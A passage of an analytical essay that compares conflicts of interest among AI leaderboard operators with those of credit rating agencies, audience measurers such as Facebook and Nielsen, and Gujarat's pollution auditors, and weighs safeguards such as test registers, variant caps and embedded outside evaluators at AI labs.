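A $2.25 billion credit line that Disney arranged in 2005 shows how these loans work. The interest rate was 0.13 percentage points above a standard market rate if Disney was rated A+ or A, and 0.14 points above it if Disney was rated A−. A downgrade from A+ to A would not have raised Disney's interest on this loan, but a further downgrade to A− would have added up to $225,000 a year. An agency that ignored its client's interests would treat the two downgrades alike.

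Herpfer and Maturana studied 1,988 such loans to 510 borrowers between 2000 and 2016. On average, a borrower had a 2.57% chance of a downgrade in any quarter. When a downgrade would have raised the interest rate by about 0.12 percentage points more than usual (one standard deviation), the chance was 0.67 percentage points lower:

0.67 / 2.57 ≈ 26%

Over a year, that means about seven downgrades per hundred borrowers instead of ten. The downgrades that did happen came about 155 days later for the same difference in cost.

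Companies that expect to do well might choose loans with steep penalties because they don't expect to pay them. Herpfer and Maturana therefore also compared different quarters of the same loan, after its terms were fixed, and found an effect about twice as large. The effect was stronger when the agency's own rating determined the interest rate, and generally for clients likely to bring in more fees. It didn't appear in loans whose interest depended on accounting ratios, where a downgrade wouldn't have changed the rate.

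Borrowers facing an expensive downgrade might also hide bad news from the agency. To check whether this explained their main result, Herpfer and Maturana looked at oil, gas and mining companies after commodity prices halved in 2014 and 2015, when these companies were visibly in trouble. The agencies still mainly downgraded the companies for which a downgrade cost less. But the sample contains only 16 downgrades in those industries during the slump, so this test is weaker evidence than the main result.

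#### Who noticed?

The banks that made the loans seem to have allowed for lenient ratings. When a loan's terms made downgrades more expensive, by one standard deviation on average, the bank charged an initial interest margin about 6% higher. Larger penalties should protect the lender and make the loan cheaper if the terms work as intended, so the higher margin is consistent with the bank expecting the agency to hold back on downgrades.

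Later buyers seem to have allowed for this less. Loans with expensive downgrades at first sold for less than other loans, but their relative price began to rise most of a year after the loans were made and was about 2% higher after three years. Banks also sold these loans more often and sooner. The evidence on later buyers is thin, though, because Herpfer and Maturana had resale prices for only 75 loans.

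If the pattern is real, experts who could have complained about lenient ratings were able to avoid the cost by charging for the risk and selling the loan. Experienced AI buyers could be in a similar position if they privately discount a leaderboard while less experienced buyers take it at face value.

#### Did penalties change the agencies' behaviour?

In February 2015, S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle with the US Department of Justice over its ratings of mortgage products and CDOs, and in January 2017, Moody's agreed to pay $864 million. Both acknowledged that they hadn't followed their own standards.

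Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that agencies became more willing to make expensive downgrades after S&P's settlement. Their data end in December 2016, less than two years after that settlement and before Moody's settled, so the test could have missed a modest improvement. But the agencies' reluctance was fairly steady from 2001 to 2016, which makes it unlikely that the crisis or the threat of lawsuits had already changed it much.

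Tougher law can also make a rater more cautious without making it more accurate. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that after the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010, agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative to investors. An AI evaluator that feared lawsuits might likewise lower every model's safety score, and buyers would learn little about which models were safer.

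### What keeps the agencies honest?

S&P claimed in 2007 that "reputation is more important than revenues", according to an analyst's report that Becker and Milbourn cite. Some evidence supports this. Covitz and Harrison studied about 2,000 rating changes between 1997 and 2002, according to a 2017 review by Bae and colleagues, and found that investors anticipated downgrades less for large issuers than for small ones. If agencies had delayed downgrades to protect their largest clients, investors should have seen those downgrades coming, and bond prices should have fallen well in advance. Bae and colleagues conclude that agencies catered to issuers far less when rating corporate bonds than when rating structured products such as CDOs.

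Covitz and Harrison's finding conflicts less with Herpfer and Maturana's than it seems to. Covitz and Harrison compared large clients with small ones, while Herpfer and Maturana compared downgrades that cost the client a lot with those that cost little. An agency could be strict with large clients on average and still hesitate over a downgrade that would cost a client money.

Competition from agencies paid by investors appears to improve the ratings that issuers pay for. Egan-Jones is a smaller agency that charges investors. The review reports that after it began rating a company, S&P's ratings of that company came down and responded more to signs of risk in the market. Fitch's arrival may have had the opposite effect because Fitch, like S&P, sold its ratings to issuers.

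In *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, Badoer, Demiroglu and James (2019) checked S&P's ratings against those of Egan-Jones. Among companies with the same S&P rating, those that S&P rated more generously than Egan-Jones did were riskier and defaulted more often. Companies that Egan-Jones rated more generously had default rates no different from those of companies on which the two agreed. Honest disagreement between the agencies should produce errors in both directions. James had worked as a paid expert for S&P, which makes a finding unfavourable to S&P somewhat more persuasive.

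Badoer and colleagues also found that investors demanded higher yields from the companies S&P had overrated, so at least some investors recognized that the ratings were too high. An earlier study in the review found no such correction. Companies may benefit less from an inflated rating than the rating alone suggests, but evidently they still benefit enough to want one.

Agencies paid by investors also have conflicts of interest, because an investor who owns a bond wants its rating to rise. The SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for falsely claiming that it didn't know its clients' investment positions. *Investor-Paid Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2020) reports an experiment in which raters paid by investors favoured their clients' positions, though less when they expected sophisticated investors to examine the rating.

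Ahmed even argues that charging issuers can work better than charging investors. In his model, good companies will borrow from banks if ratings don't distinguish them from bad companies, so an agency has to give informative ratings to keep its best clients. He found that ratings became more informative for the affected borrowers after two events made bank loans more competitive with bonds. Much of the junk-bond market closed in 1989, and a 1994 law let banks expand across state lines. For AI, this suggests that a leaderboard's operator has the most reason to make it accurate when the best labs can easily prove their quality some other way.

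### How well does the comparison fit AI evaluation?

In both AI evaluation and credit ratings, the companies being rated provide much of the money and have some choice over which results the public sees. These two features caused most concern in the credit rating studies. AI evaluation is closer to the rating of CDOs than of ordinary bonds. Banks could run an agency's software themselves and redesign a CDO before asking for a rating, much as a lab can test several variants before choosing one to release. A few banks also brought in most of the CDO business, just as a few labs make most of the leading models. Companies that issue ordinary bonds are too numerous to have that kind of bargaining power individually.

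A bank that disliked a proposed CDO rating could pay a small fee to break the contract and take the deal to another agency, so an agency's full fee depended on the rating it gave. Arena's reported charge for volume doesn't depend on the result. The CDO evidence therefore applies more strongly to repeat business, or to help with a launch, which a lab would hardly buy to advertise a bad score.

Regulation gave high ratings a value that had little to do with their accuracy. In 2003 the SEC approved ratings from the Canadian agency DBRS for use in its rules. The review by Bae and colleagues reports that borrowing costs then fell for companies that DBRS rated higher than S&P and Moody's did, particularly near the investment-grade boundary. A DBRS rating that was the same or lower made no difference. If investors had just trusted DBRS more, its lower ratings should have mattered too.

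Labs don't generally need a leaderboard score to sell a model, so AI evaluators lack this protected demand. Customers can ignore a discredited ranking more easily than a pension fund could ignore S&P. That would change if governments wrote particular scores into their rules. South Korea has taken a small step in that direction by using Artificial Analysis' index to judge entrants to a national programme.

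AI scores are also quicker to check than credit ratings were, because outsiders can retest a released model, as Epoch AI did with OpenAI's o3. Investors in CDOs rarely had enough information to repeat the rating agency's work. But repeating a test only shows whether the evaluator ran it properly, not whether it measures what buyers need, and outsiders can't repeat private tests of unreleased models.

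Credit ratings can be checked against later defaults, but AI leaderboards have no equivalent check. This check is slow because few highly rated companies default in any year, so researchers need thousands of ratings to find a pattern. But Baghai and Becker needed default data to show that the Indian agencies' customers hadn't earned their better ratings. Without it, the agencies could have replied that they knew those companies better. If researchers found that labs scored higher with the evaluators they paid, an evaluator could give the same reply, and no later event would show whether it was true.

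## What does the history of advertising metrics show?

An audience count should be easier to check than a credit rating, because it describes something that has already happened. But advertisers can rarely check one themselves. A company that buys a magazine page can't see how many people read it, and a company that buys an online ad can't see whether a person or a program loaded it. Both have to trust someone else's count, which often sets the price:

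price of the ad = price per thousand × (audience / 1,000)

A magazine that charges advertisers $20 per thousand readers can sell a page for $2,000 if it reports 100,000 readers and $2,400 if it reports 120,000, even if its actual readership hasn't changed. Where the price isn't tied so directly to the count, a high count still helps a seller win business from its competitors.

Some sellers count their own audiences, as Facebook does. In television, an outside company, usually Nielsen, counts the audience and sells the figures to networks, agencies and advertisers. An audit body checks the methods and records of whoever does the counting. An AI lab that announces its own benchmark scores is in Facebook's position, while Arena and Artificial Analysis are closer to Nielsen.

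### Facebook's average viewing time

For two years Facebook overstated how long people watched videos on its site, according to the Benton Institute's *Facebook Reaches Proposed Settlement in Video Measurement Lawsuit*. The average should have been the total viewing time divided by all views. Facebook divided the total only by views that lasted at least three seconds, which left out everyone who scrolled straight past. The size of the error therefore depended on how many people did so:

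reported average / true average = all views / views of at least three seconds

The table applies this to two invented videos with 100 views each. Everyone who scrolls past watches for one second.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers who stay | 30, for 20 seconds each | 90, for 10 seconds each |
| Total viewing time | 670 seconds | 910 seconds |
| True average | 6.7 seconds | 9.1 seconds |
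| Average by Facebook's method | 22.3 seconds | 10.1 seconds |

People watched video B for longer on average, but Facebook's method would have given video A a much higher average. The error inflated the average most for the videos that people were most likely to skip, so it could mislead even an advertiser who only wanted to compare videos.

Facebook admitted the mistake in September 2016 and told an ad-buying agency that it had inflated viewing times by 60% to 80%, Fortune (2018) reported. Advertisers who sued said the inflation was 150% to 900%. By the formula above, 56% to 63% of views lasted at least three seconds if Facebook's range is right, and only 10% to 40% did if the advertisers' range is right. Both ranges could be right for different videos.

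The two sides also disagreed about when Facebook learned of the problem. The company said it had found it a month before disclosing it. The advertisers, who had reviewed about 80,000 pages of internal records, said Facebook had known since January 2015. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $40 million but called the suit "without merit", according to Fortune (2019). Because of the settlement, no court ruled on the larger figure or the earlier date.

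Facebook's main defence was that the error didn't affect billing. The advertisers replied that it made video ads look more valuable and so raised their price, according to MediaPost's *Facebook To Pay $40 Million To Settle Lawsuit Over Inflated Video Metrics*. These claims can both be true because Facebook sells ads by auction. It could bill advertisers correctly for what they bid, even if they bid too much because they overestimated the ads' value. Similarly, Arena's free leaderboard could affect its income by helping to sell private tests.

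### Accounts that Facebook described as people

When an advertiser sets up a campaign on Facebook or Instagram, the site displays a "potential reach", an estimate of how many people could see the ad. The default figure for American adults was over 200 million people, according to Tushnet (2022) in *DZ Reserve v. Meta*. The figure was actually an estimate of accounts. Judge Thomas (2024) explained in the appeal court opinion *DZ Reserve v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that accounts always outnumbered people because some people have several, businesses and clubs have their own, and people and bots create fake ones. Meta, Facebook's parent company, removed some fake and duplicate accounts, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

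The size of the gap is disputed. *Facebook User Reach Litigation*, a page by the advertisers' law firm, Cohen Milstein, alleges an overstatement of 200% to 400%. It gives the example of 18- to 34-year-olds in Chicago, where the estimate was about four times the number of real users. That ratio can't be typical of the whole country, because it would mean that only about 50 million American adults were using Facebook and Instagram.

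The advertisers' lawyers obtained internal documents that bear on Facebook's motive. In their request to bring a class action, in which a few advertisers sue on behalf of many, the lawyers wrote that senior executives had blocked a staff proposal to reduce the inflation because it would have had a "significant" effect on revenue (Cohen Milstein, 2021). Executives also rejected proposals to stop describing accounts as people, although they admitted that the wording was inaccurate. In autumn 2018 the product manager responsible for potential reach found another source of inflation and wrote that Facebook was "misleading advertisers".

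The lawyers chose these quotations, and no jury has heard Meta's answer to them. If they are fair, the company kept a measurement it knew was wrong because correcting it would cost money. This evidence came out because a court could order Facebook to hand over its records, and outsiders couldn't have found it by studying the numbers. Nobody has published comparable documents about an operator of an AI leaderboard.

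Facebook argued that its estimates weren't guarantees and didn't affect billing, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court To Decide Whether Meta Must Face Class-Action Over Metrics*. It also pointed out that it had told advertisers since 2017 that the estimates were "not designed to match population or census estimates", and since 2020 that they depended on how many accounts each person used. Thomas wrote that neither disclosure corrected the misrepresentation, because neither clearly stated that potential reach measures accounts.

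#### Where the case stands

The courts have so far decided only who may sue and where. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2022) let the advertisers proceed as a group. One of the two named plaintiffs had spent more than $1 million on Meta's ads and the other about $379, far too little to justify a lawsuit of his own. In March 2024 the appeal court upheld the group's claim for damages by two votes to one. The dissenting judge thought the advertisers' circumstances differed too much for one trial. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear Meta's appeal in January 2025 and that the advertisers say damages could exceed $7 billion.

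The trial was due to start on 14 October 2025. That August, Meta asked the court to send most of the advertisers to private arbitration, under a clause that had been in its terms since 2018. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused on 2 December, because Meta had spent seven years fighting the case in court and had mentioned arbitration only once (*Order re Arbitration*, 2025). The judge had already cancelled the trial date in October because of a lapse in government funding, according to the order, though the advertisers' lawyers blame an earlier appeal by Meta.

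Meta appealed against the refusal the next day, and the case is on hold until the appeal court rules, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) in Meta's financial report for the first quarter of 2026. In late November 2026, the advertisers' lawyers listed no later ruling. More than eight years after the first complaint, no court has decided whether Meta defrauded anyone.

### When Nielsen counted too few viewers

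Nielsen estimates television audiences by recording what a panel of households watches. During the Covid pandemic its staff couldn't visit homes to repair equipment or recruit new households, and the panel deteriorated. The Media Rating Council, the American industry body that audits audience measurement, estimated that Nielsen had undercounted viewing by adults aged 18 to 49 by 2% to 6% in February 2021. At a fixed price per viewer, a network that should have earned $1 billion from those viewers would have lost $20 million to $60 million.

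The networks pay Nielsen for its ratings and use them to sell ads, so they had reason to object, and they did so through their trade group, the Video Advertising Bureau. The Media Rating Council suspended its accreditation of Nielsen's national and local television ratings in September 2021 and restored it for the national ratings in April 2023. In the meantime, networks and advertisers mostly kept using Nielsen's figures because they had no established replacement. AI researchers who distrust leaderboards but keep consulting them are in much the same position.

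The Video Advertising Bureau was also involved in the Facebook case. The original lawsuit drew on its report that Facebook's reach estimates exceeded the population in every state, according to MediaPost's *Advertisers Battle '11th-Hour' Meta Arbitration Bid*. This must refer to particular age groups, since Facebook's estimate for all American adults was lower than the adult population. Television networks compete with Facebook for advertising, so they stood to lose from its inflated audience as well as from Nielsen's low count. The audit of Chatbot Arena similarly began with a complaint from a company whose model seemed to be getting too few battles.

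### Do verification firms miss automated traffic?

Online advertisers also pay verification firms to check that people, rather than bots, see their ads. Two of the largest, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, charge mainly by the number of ads they check, so most of their income is activity revenue. In March 2025 Adalytics, a small research company, reported that these two firms and a third, HUMAN Security, had often failed to keep ads away from bots, including some that identified themselves as bots.

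The firms disputed the report. DoubleVerify said Adalytics had confused two services. One tries to stop an advertiser from bidding to show an ad to a bot. The other removes bot visits from the count after the ad has appeared, so the advertiser doesn't pay for them. DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in May 2025. Adalytics sells its own analysis to advertisers, so it too could gain from doubts about the larger firms.

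Outside researchers can't easily settle the disagreement, because they can see that an ad reached a bot but not whether the verification firm later removed it from the count. Advertisers could check by comparing their bills with the firms' records of bot visits. Readers of Arena's leaderboard also can't tell whether a vote was later discarded, and they have no bills to use for a similar check.

### Who checks the measurers?

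Publishers used to announce their own sales figures, and advertisers had little reason to believe them. In 1914 American advertisers, agencies and publishers founded the Audit Bureau of Circulations, which checked the sales figures of newspapers and magazines against the publishers' records. The bureau has been called the Alliance for Audited Media since 2012.

Broadcasting needed a different kind of audit because stations have no sales records, and outside companies estimate their audiences. In 1960, Oren Harris, a congressman from Arkansas, began investigating the accuracy of broadcast ratings. Public hearings ran from March 1963 to September 1964, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The congressional committee preferred self-regulation with independent audits to government control, and the industry set up the Broadcast Rating Council. It was later renamed the Electronic Media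 Rating Council and then the Media Rating Council, according to Barrett Media's *What Is the Media Rating Council, and Why Does it Exist?*. The council gives 1963 as its founding year, while Barrett Media gives 1964.

Whichever date is correct, the industry created the council before the committee delivered its final report in January 1966. Broadcasters acted while Congress could still have regulated them, so the council's origin is weak evidence that an industry will set up an audit without outside pressure.

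#### What accreditation means

Accreditation is voluntary. When a ratings company applies, the council first audits its service, according to the *Select Committee Report* (2005), a review of television ratings. The audit checks whether the company meets the council's minimum standards for ethics and for disclosing its methods, and whether it follows its own stated procedures. For a television panel, the audit covers how the company recruits households and handles faulty equipment.

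An accredited figure can still be wrong if the procedures miss something. The council had accredited bot-detection services from DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science before Adalytics published its report. Accreditation didn't settle whether the services worked well enough, though this doesn't prove either side right.

The council's members, who include television networks, agencies and advertisers, fund it, as MediaPost's *The MRC Vs. The JIC* notes. The company under audit pays for the audit, much as issuers pay for their credit ratings, but it can't shop for a lenient auditor because the council appoints the accounting firm.

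The members' votes are a more serious weakness. Each member has one vote, but a large media group can have several because its subsidiaries join separately. In 2004 media companies such as NBC and Viacom, which sell advertising, held 21 of the 92 votes, and advertising agencies held 8. The *Select Committee Report* attributes the 21 votes to four companies, but its individual figures add up to 21 only if Fox is included as a fifth. Sellers with that much influence might be quicker to punish an undercount than an overcount.

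### How far does the comparison with AI evaluation go?

#### Errors that flatter the seller

A seller has more reason to look for an error that costs it money than for one that brings money in. The cases fit this idea, since the networks pursued Nielsen's undercount while Facebook's executives, if the advertisers' lawyers are right, protected an overcount. But they don't show that errors in the seller's favor generally last longer. Nielsen's undercount probably began in 2020, so it may have lasted nearly as long as Facebook's video overcount. The cases also include only errors that somebody noticed.

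AI labs have a similar reason to stay quiet about scores that are too high. Their competitors have more reason to complain, though, because each place one lab gains on a leaderboard is a place another loses. Labs can see when they lose a place, whereas nothing on the screens of Facebook's small advertisers showed that the audience was inflated. But labs can't see one another's private tests, so they can't object to them.

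#### What counts as a view or a vote

Both Facebook cases were about how the company defined a metric. It measured viewing time but used the wrong views in the calculation, and it counted accounts but called them people. Arena's operator makes similar choices when it decides which votes to discard and whether to count a vote from a visitor who only wanted to chat with one model.

Advertisers pay by the number of viewers, so a definition that inflates every audience by 20% can cost them 20% more per real viewer. Leaderboard readers mostly care about the order of the models, which wouldn't change if a rule raised every score equally. A definition affects the ranking only if it helps some models more than others, as the three-second rule helped videos that people tended to skip.

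Arena's vote total is closer to an ordinary audience figure. The published totals differ widely, so customers need to know what counts as a vote, just as Facebook's advertisers needed to know what counted as a person.

#### Buyers who can demand an audit

Advertisers and their agencies spend enough to insist on audited figures, and they have belonged to the audit bodies from the start. Most readers of AI leaderboards pay nothing, have no contract with the operator and don't know one another. The labs have more influence because they pay the operators, but they are also being ranked. Subscribers to Artificial Analysis, or a government that uses its index to choose suppliers, would be better placed to ask for an audit.

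Buyers have limited influence in advertising too. Nielsen kept its customers through 19 months without accreditation for its national ratings, and the advertisers suing Facebook are still waiting for a trial. Small buyers in particular had to rely on the courts.

AI leaderboards would also be harder to audit than television ratings. A television viewer either watched a programme or didn't, so an auditor can compare Nielsen's panel with a separate survey. An audit of Arena could cover its vote counts and published rules, but not how good a model is.

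## Which safeguards reduce the distortion, and how should a reader discount a score?

An outside audit is one way to make a leaderboard harder to distort. Other safeguards would change which tests count, who scores them or who pays. Nobody has run a controlled trial of any of these safeguards on an AI leaderboard, so the best evidence comes from pollution audits in India.

### Registering every test

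An operator could list each private test in a public register before it starts, then publish all the results, including those of variants the lab abandoned. A lab could still release its top scorer, but readers would know how many variants it was chosen from and could discount its score, since picking the highest result favors lucky ones.

Arena already does something similar for released models. Once it starts testing one, nobody can pause or stop the test, and Arena publishes the score at the end. Only tests of unreleased models can end without a public result. Dave and colleagues argue that compulsory disclosure and independent audits have helped stabilise information in clinical trials and aviation. Their argument is a reason to try a register in AI, though it doesn't show how well one would work.

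Labs have reasons to resist a public list of their variants. It could show competitors what they are working on, and a poor score for an abandoned experiment could make an embarrassing headline. The operator would reveal much less by publishing only the number of variants and the votes each received, which is enough to estimate the role of luck. But no operator's register can cover tests that a lab runs elsewhere, such as those with its own paid raters.

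### Limiting the number of variants

A cap on private variants has to be low to do much good. If each variant gets 3,000 votes, the luckiest of 27 identical variants will look about 13 points better than it is. A cap of 10 would reduce that only to 10 points, while a cap of three would reduce it to about 5.

A low cap would also shrink the lasting advantage a lab gains by testing more variants than its competitors. If the variants' true scores have a spread of 15 points, the best of 27 will be about 28 points more popular than the average variant, and the best of three will be about 12 points more popular.

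With a cap on variants, a lab with many good candidates would learn less about which one people prefer, and an operator that charges by volume would sell fewer tests. Labs might get around the cap by submitting variants through a partner or calling each one a new model, so the operator would need a clear rule about what counts as a variant.

### Starting the count again at launch

An operator can remove the luck with less disruption by leaving the test votes out of the public score. The lab still gets the private results it paid for, and the ranking loses only the test votes for the variant the lab released.

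The new score, based only on fresh votes, is less precise at first, with a standard error of about 11 points after 1,000 votes. If the operator instead pools those votes with 3,000 test votes for the best of 27 identical variants, the score will be about 10 points too high on average. The two methods are about equally inaccurate at this stage, but errors in the fresh score can go either way, while pooling favours whichever lab tested the most variants. As fresh votes accumulate, the score based on them alone soon becomes more accurate than the pooled one.

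Labs may object because they want a score to quote on launch day, when the press is paying attention. Arena compromises by publishing the score early and labeling it "preliminary".

### Keeping sales away from scoring

An operator could bar the people who sell evaluations from choosing tests, filtering votes or deciding which models appear. It could also keep the scorers' pay independent of sales.

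Credit ratings provide some evidence for this. In another study of a single agency, Griffin and Tang compared the team that rated new CDOs with the team that monitored them afterwards. The monitoring team was further from the business side and its judgements were more accurate, according to a summary by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The monitoring team may also have had newer information, so distance from sales may not explain the whole difference.

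US law restricts which other services auditors and rating agencies can sell to the companies they check. A similar rule for AI could stop a benchmark publisher from selling launch support to a lab it ranks, but operators would lose income that helps keep their leaderboards free. Separating the staff who run public and private tests costs less, but it is hard in a small company where the same few experts run both, and the owners still have an interest in both.

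### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. They did so even though audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, firms couldn't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report.

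Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose 233 to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a modest profit.
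- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To judge accuracy, the researchers compared each auditor's readings with the repeat visits:

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of repeat readings

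The score gives equal weight to the average error for water pollutants and the average error for air pollutants. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so the score mainly measures consistent bias.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many were just below it, which was enough to avoid the regulator's attention and less suspicious than a wide margin might have been. The new system cut false readings by 23 percentage points, to about 6%.

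The factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The reductions were largest at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the result can't be due to better auditors replacing worse ones.

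The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because all the chosen factories got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat visits, a factory could bribe a well-paid auditor. If factories could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that pay for accuracy helped in the second year.

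The new system cost about 21,000 rupees more per audit, not counting the repeat visits. The researchers raised the money themselves, so a permanent version would need a lasting source of funds.

For AI, the closest equivalent would be an independent body that picks an evaluator for each model, pays it from a common fund and hires someone else to repeat a random share of the tests. A fixed benchmark is easy to repeat. On a crowd-vote arena, careful judges could vote again on a sample of battles, although honest people often disagree about open-ended answers.

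The main difference between Gujarat's audits and Arena is that Gujarat's factories had to submit an audit and the regulator could close those that broke the rules, while no lab has to appear on Arena. Without that pressure, an AI evaluator might report more accurately and labs might still change nothing. Still, Gujarat's old system shows the risk of relying on written rules alone.

### The reform that credit ratings didn't get

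The United States considered assigning credit rating agencies in a similar way. Section 939F of the Dodd–Frank Act required the SEC to study a system in which an independent body, rather than the issuer, would choose who rated structured products such as CDOs. The SEC's staff reported in December 2012, but the SEC never adopted the system. One objection to assignment is that an agency guaranteed a share of the work has less reason to do it well. In Gujarat, repeat visits and accuracy pay were meant to give auditors a reason to do good work.

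Smaller reforms left more of the conflict in place. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required payment upfront. This resembles the information fee in Wang and Xu's model, which an agency collects whatever it reports, but issuers could still choose the agency. Wang and Xu also found that letting agencies publish unrequested ratings reduces rating inflation but doesn't end it as long as issuers remain the agencies' main source of income. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

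### A common fund for AI evaluation

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a shared fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. No single lab could then cut off an evaluator that gave it a bad result. But the labs together would still supply the money, and they might all dislike an evaluator with high standards. Someone other than the labs would need to choose the evaluators, as in Gujarat.

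At least one lab agrees that evaluators should be funded differently. In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, but said the money should come from pooled or government funds, which don't yet exist (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence as one requirement for an evaluator, including holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture's two business ties make that requirement harder to meet.

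### What can evaluators inside a lab publish?

Several labs now let outside evaluators study safety on their premises. These evaluators don't produce rankings, but a leaderboard auditor might ask for terms like the ones they negotiated.

Dave and colleagues report that evaluators used the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025 to propose minimum conditions for independent work, covering access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal over conflicts of interest. A ban on pay that depends on results would prevent the crudest form of catering, but operators could still charge by volume, which can make them want repeat business.

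*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but didn't change any of its conclusions.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. They have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove some sensitive material.

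In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, and lets the company request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) gives Apollo's more detailed terms.

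| | METR's October review of Anthropic | METR's November review of Anthropic | Apollo's work at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can block | The whole review, or any part | Non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can disclose about this | It disclosed that there were no redactions | Whether there were redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect its conclusions |

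The right to disclose redactions matters because readers can be more cautious about a conclusion when they know some of the evidence is missing. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks had been low but thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Evaluators can evidently publish some unwelcome findings under these terms.

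OpenAI has another way to limit what Apollo publishes. Apollo can't use information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

Critics consider the access too narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one selected training run and the agreed access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's own alignment tests. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, since its findings are mainly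 for OpenAI's researchers.

Before METR's staff moved in, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave them. Gyges also noted that METR shares a research centre with some AI lab employees and has disclosed strong social ties between its staff and people at AI companies. The later ban on vetoes addresses part of this criticism, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

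Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) calls evaluators under contract "second-party", to distinguish them from independent third parties. Second parties can see more than third parties but have more to lose by criticising. Stanford CRFM also wants AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith, because terms of service often forbid automated data collection. Leaderboard operators could make the same promise. The audit of Chatbot Arena relied on a script that voted on the site, and Arena might want to block similar audits in future.

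Regulators may eventually set common standards. In the June 2026 *Call for participants*, the European Commission's AI Office asked experts how much independence and what qualifications outside evaluators of the most powerful general-purpose models should have.

An auditor with this kind of access to Arena could check the discarded votes, the private tests and the list of customers, none of which outsiders can see. Arena has published its ranking code and says anyone can audit the leaderboard with its public data, but it releases only a fraction of the data it collects. Customers might object to an auditor seeing their unreleased models' results, but the auditor could report totals without naming any models.

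### Leaderboards without a single operator

In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the operator with a community whose members check each other. Their platform, PeerBench, would run models in a sealed environment on secret questions. Before a test, its writers would publish a hash, a short code calculated from the questions and answers. Anyone could recalculate the hash later to check that nobody had changed the questions or answers. The community would replace some questions each round and release old ones for inspection. Contributors would gain or lose influence according to their record, and labs would pay only for computing costs.

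PeerBench is still mainly a proposal, though a prototype exists. A hash can show that nobody altered a question, but not that the question was good or that its author kept it secret. If a lab refuses to put its model in someone else's sealed environment, PeerBench's questions will be as exposed as any other publisher's. PeerBench would also need many experts, whose time is expensive, and computing fees wouldn't cover their pay.

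*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording evaluation decisions on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can quietly change. Automated checks, AI models and human experts would vote, with more influence for those who put more money at stake. The design guarantees correct decisions only under the paper's assumptions and only if less than about 30% of participation is dishonest. In tests, its accuracy was 72.4%. Recording a decision permanently does not make it correct, and weighting votes by money could give rich labs an advantage. Auditors would also earn money for each piece of work they checked, so TRUST would need penalties strong enough to stop them from putting volume before accuracy.

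### How to read a leaderboard

A reader can't install any of these safeguards, but can check how much a score depends on their absence.

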